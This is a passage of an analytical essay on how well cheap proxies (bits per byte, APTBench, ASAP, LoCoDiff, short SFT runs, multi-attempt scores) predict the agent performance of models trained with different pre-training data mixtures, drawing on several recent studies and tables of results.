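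| HumanEval (short Python programs) | −0.394 |

The agreement is impressive, but the bottom two rows suggest that HumanEval, which several code-ratio studies relied on, is a poor guide to choosing a mixture for an agent. MBPP can't separate the models because they all do well on it. Yu and colleagues point out that the base models all score between 67 and 86 on MBPP, while the post-trained models range from 39 to 81 on SWE-bench Verified.

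The researchers give no error margins, and each post-trained model was trained with a different company's recipe. To control for the recipes, they gave three of the base models the same SFT, and all three measures ranked them correctly. But three models is a very small sample, and some of the measures agreed less well with other source trajectories.

### Questions made from agent tasks

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) turns agent tasks into questions that a base model can answer, because general benchmarks predicted agent performance poorly. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by up to 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training.

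The researchers make a question by cutting a successful trajectory at some step and asking the model to choose the next plan from a list or to write the next command. The wrong plans come from later steps of the same trajectory, or from a language model that drops or reorders steps in the right plan. Other questions ask which patch fixes a bug, or which statements in a report are supported by a web page. There are 3,727 questions on software engineering and 2,255 on web research.

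Yu and colleagues ran APTBench on ten base models. Scores on its software questions had a rank correlation of 0.879 with SWE-bench Verified scores, and scores on its web research questions had a rank correlation of 0.903. The research questions predicted software repair at least as well as the software questions did, which is a little odd. Perhaps both sets mainly measure how strong a model is overall.

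An audit by the same team supports that suspicion. They checked 1,682 of the software questions, mostly with automated reviewers, and judged 43% invalid because the marked answer was wrong or was not the only right one. In one question, two options had identical wording but only one counted as correct. A benchmark this flawed can still rank ten models well if they differ greatly, but it would be much less useful for choosing between pre-training mixes with 25% and 35% agent data.

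Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% on the software questions, while the similarly sized SmolLM3-3B averaged 24.3%. They think the main reason for the gap is that some developers tailored their pre-training data to agents. That may be right, but models from different developers also differ in many other ways.

### Running base models as agents

The most direct test is to let the base model attempt the task. Yu and colleagues tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified, and five solved nothing. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, probably because its developers had trained it on more text in the format of agent runs. However, three of the others outperformed it after post-training.

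Part of the APTBench team has since built ASAP, which works around the format problem (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*). ASAP presents the task to the base model as a log to continue, with reasoning in ordinary prose and commands between tags. The log opens with three steps from another model's run, which the team checks for anything that gives away the solution. If the base model repeats itself or submits without editing anything, it gets one hint. With this help, six base models solved between 7% and 38% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

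These scores depend heavily on the help the model gets during testing. On a sample of 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B solved 33% with the chosen format and 4% when it had to write everything as JSON, a strict data format. Without the three opening steps, it solved 24%. Scores are comparable only between models tested in exactly the same way.

The same team used ASAP to follow its own 30-billion-parameter model through five stages of training. SWE-bench Verified rose from 10.2% at the end of stage two to 27.3% at the end of stage three, the first stage to include trajectory-like data. This is the closest thing to direct evidence from a base model that agent data produces agent skill. But stage three also lengthened the training context from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, and an agent repairing software needs a long context, so the result can't separate the effect of the data from that of the longer context.

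In the recorded runs, 97% of the model's tool calls were valid by the end of stage two, but only 36% of its runs produced a patch that could be applied to the code. After stage three, 64% did. The model had learned the syntax of tool calls before it saw any trajectories, and it gained the habit of editing and testing afterwards.

ASAP also detected changes that conventional benchmarks did not. Over the last third of stage three, the ASAP score rose by 4.4 points, while the average of the team's conventional benchmarks rose by 0.1.

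To see whether the ranking would last, they gave four of the public base models the same light SFT on 70,000 examples:

| Base model | ASAP score | Score after the same SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.4% | 19.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1% | 18.7% |

The four models ranked in the same order after SFT, which the researchers sensibly treat as a consistency check, given the small number of models. SFT added about 12 points to the two weakest models and about 3 to the two strongest, so the gap between the second and third models shrank from 14 points to 5. If a mixture raises the ASAP score by teaching what SFT would have taught anyway, the score will overstate the mixture's benefit.

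### Where the proxies failed NVIDIA

All these correlations come from comparing models from different developers, or very different stages of one model. A developer choosing a mixture compares versions of one model that may differ by two or three points. Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA were making such a choice, and their low-compute measurements worked less well than they had hoped.

They tracked four. LoCoDiff gives the model the full edit history of a file and asks it to write out the final version. RepoBench asks for the next line of code where the answer depends on other files. The other two are bits per byte, on held-out code repositories and on the decisive steps of trajectories, following Yu and colleagues. The scores for their smaller Nemotron model were:

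| Mid-training tokens | LoCoDiff, files reproduced exactly | RepoBench | Bits per byte, repositories | Bits per byte, decisive steps | SWE-bench Verified after full SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 70.1 | 0.238 | 0.171 | 60.7 |
| 100 billion | 21.5% | 71.2 | 0.228 | 0.144 | 64.1 |
| 500 billion | 26.8% | 72.4 | 0.217 | 0.140 | 64.5 |

Although everything improves together here, Singhal and colleagues found that the measures did not follow post-training results closely enough to guide decisions about the recipe. They give no correlation and don't publish the cases where the measures misled them, so it is unclear which measure failed or by how much.

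LoCoDiff scores can rise because the pre-training data closely resembles the test. In two runs of 10 billion tokens, a blend without edit histories and other diffs reproduced 1.3% of files exactly, and a blend in which they made up half of the tokens reproduced 29.8%. The second run also beat the full 500-billion-token run, whose blend was only 3% diffs. But some of the diff data consists of a file's starting version, its edits and its final version, which is almost exactly the LoCoDiff exercise, so the high score reflects practice at that exercise. A developer who chose the mixture by LoCoDiff would make half the corpus diffs without knowing whether that improves agent performance, because there is no agent score for the half-diff model.

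Bits per byte may have the same weakness in a milder form. Among the three base models that Yu and colleagues put through identical SFT, a drop of 0.057 in bits per byte went with a gain of 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. At that rate, the drop of 0.031 over NVIDIA's mid-training run would have come with a gain of about 18 points, but the actual gain was 3.8. The comparison is rough because the two studies took their decisive steps from different benchmarks. One possible explanation for the smaller gain is that the mid-training blend contained trajectories. A model can learn from these how agents typically write their edits, which lowers bits per byte, without becoming much better at finding the right edit.

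I think most of the apparent conflict between the two NVIDIA papers, which share several authors, comes from which models they compare. Base models from different companies differ in size, data and general quality, and a good probe detects all of these differences. Variants of one recipe don't differ in these ways, so their probe scores differ only because of small real effects and whatever happens to raise scores on that probe.

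### Short fine-tuning runs as a test

NVIDIA fine-tuned every candidate in the same way and then ran the same agent benchmarks on each, with three to eight attempts per task on most benchmarks. The team used the short SFT, of 33 billion tokens, for quick feedback and the full SFT for its main claims, with identical data drawn from about 430,000 trajectories.

Short SFT is a proxy as well, at a third of the cost. Singhal and colleagues say that gains seen after short SFT carry over to full SFT. Their own scores allow a check. The table gives the gain from mid-training, in points, for the smaller model after 100 billion tokens and the larger after 280 billion:

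| Model and benchmark | Gain after short SFT | Gain after full SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +3.8 |
| Smaller, SWE-bench Multilingual | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Smaller, Terminal-Bench | −2.0 | +2.2 |
| Larger, SWE-bench Verified | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| Larger, SWE-bench Multilingual | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Larger, SWE-bench Pro | +0.1 | −2.1 |
| Larger, DeepSWE | +6.0 | +4.0 |
| Larger, BrowseComp | +3.0 | +3.0 |

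The direction agrees in five of eight cases. The three disagreements are all within a few points and may be noise, and the large gains hold up. A developer can therefore use short SFT to check whether mid-training helps on DeepSWE, but probably can't use it to distinguish a 10% trajectory share from a 15% one without repeating the runs.

### When a better SFT score means less from RL

If RL follows SFT, even the score after a full SFT run is only a stand-in for the finished agent's performance. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used SFT followed by RL to train hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on mathematics. For Llama 3 8B, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

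Two common practices raised the score after SFT without a matching gain after RL. The first was repeating the same examples. A Mistral model's SFT score kept improving through four passes over its SFT data, but passes beyond the second did not improve its score after RL. For a Qwen3 model, more SFT raised the SFT score but lowered the score after RL. The second practice was training on the shortest worked solutions, which are easy to learn but led to worse results after RL than a random selection.

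*When RL Fails after SFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cause by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and comparing it after 2 and 32 passes over the data. The heavily trained model scored slightly higher on MATH-500, at 15.8% against 15.2%. But its entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its predictions over possible tokens, had fallen from 0.184 to 0.024, so it usually gave one token nearly all the probability. During RL, the heavily trained model had larger gradients than the lightly trained one, but its parameters changed less and its scores improved less.

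RL needs a model that sometimes succeeds, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Suppose that after SFT, model A solves 40% of tasks every time and never solves the rest, while model B solves 80% of tasks one time in three and never solves the rest. On a single attempt, A scores 40% and B about 27%. If each task gets 64 attempts and one success is enough, A still scores 40% but B scores about 80%. B therefore looks worse on a single attempt, but RL can reward its successes on twice as many tasks.

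Kang and colleagues therefore tested whether the 64-attempt score predicts the score after RL. Across different SFT datasets, the rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for the single-attempt score. Loss on held-out examples also predicted well, but only when all the models had trained on the same kind of data. Models trained on different datasets have no fair held-out set to be compared on, and the same problem arises when comparing data mixtures.

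This might change which mixture is best. In NVIDIA's ablation, most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified came from trajectories when the model had one attempt per task, and from natural data when it had three. If the score over several attempts better predicts performance after RL, natural data is more useful to a developer who plans a lot of RL, and trajectories to one who stops at SFT. This is a guess from single runs with three attempts. Kang and colleagues studied only mathematics, and NVIDIA's one RL run was too short to settle the question.

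The findings also don't fit well with NVIDIA's limit of 10–15% on trajectories, which it justifies partly by these two papers. The damage in both papers came mostly from repeating SFT data, for up to 8 passes in one and 32 in the other, whereas NVIDIA's mid-training showed the model each trajectory about 1.3 times. The papers support limiting the number of passes over a small pool of trajectories much more directly than limiting the share of trajectories in a large mixture.

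### What a ratio chosen on benchmark loss establishes

The Hephaestus team chose its 36% agent share by measuring loss on three tool-use tests and MMLU. A high loss on correct tool calls probably means that the pre-training mixture lacked something the model needed, and this loss can be measured in models far too small to call a tool successfully. There is also some evidence that choosing a mixture by a suitable loss improves accuracy. In the Apple experiment, the mixture tuned for low loss on a high-quality dataset gave the best 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU and BoolQ, though nobody fine-tuned those models as agents.

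Benchmark loss is much weaker evidence for the exact ratio. On the three tool-use benchmarks, a model gets a low loss by assigning high probability to the right call, and SFT teaches much of that anyway. The benchmarks measure little of what ASAP found lacking in base models that already wrote valid calls, such as editing, testing and trying again. Loss is also nearly flat around the best mixture, so the difference in loss between 30% and 40% agent data is likely to be smaller than the error in any of the later links to agent performance. Choosing a ratio this way also doesn't account for how much SFT or RL will follow, which may matter as much as the ratio.

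Checking the figure properly takes a lot of compute. Comparing four agent shares by NVIDIA's method, with 100 billion tokens of mid-training and a short SFT for each, would take 532 billion tokens, before any repeats to measure noise. That is more than NVIDIA's entire 500-billion-token mid-training run. Benchmark loss takes little compute to measure, so it would be sensible to use it to cut the four candidates to two, which would halve the total.
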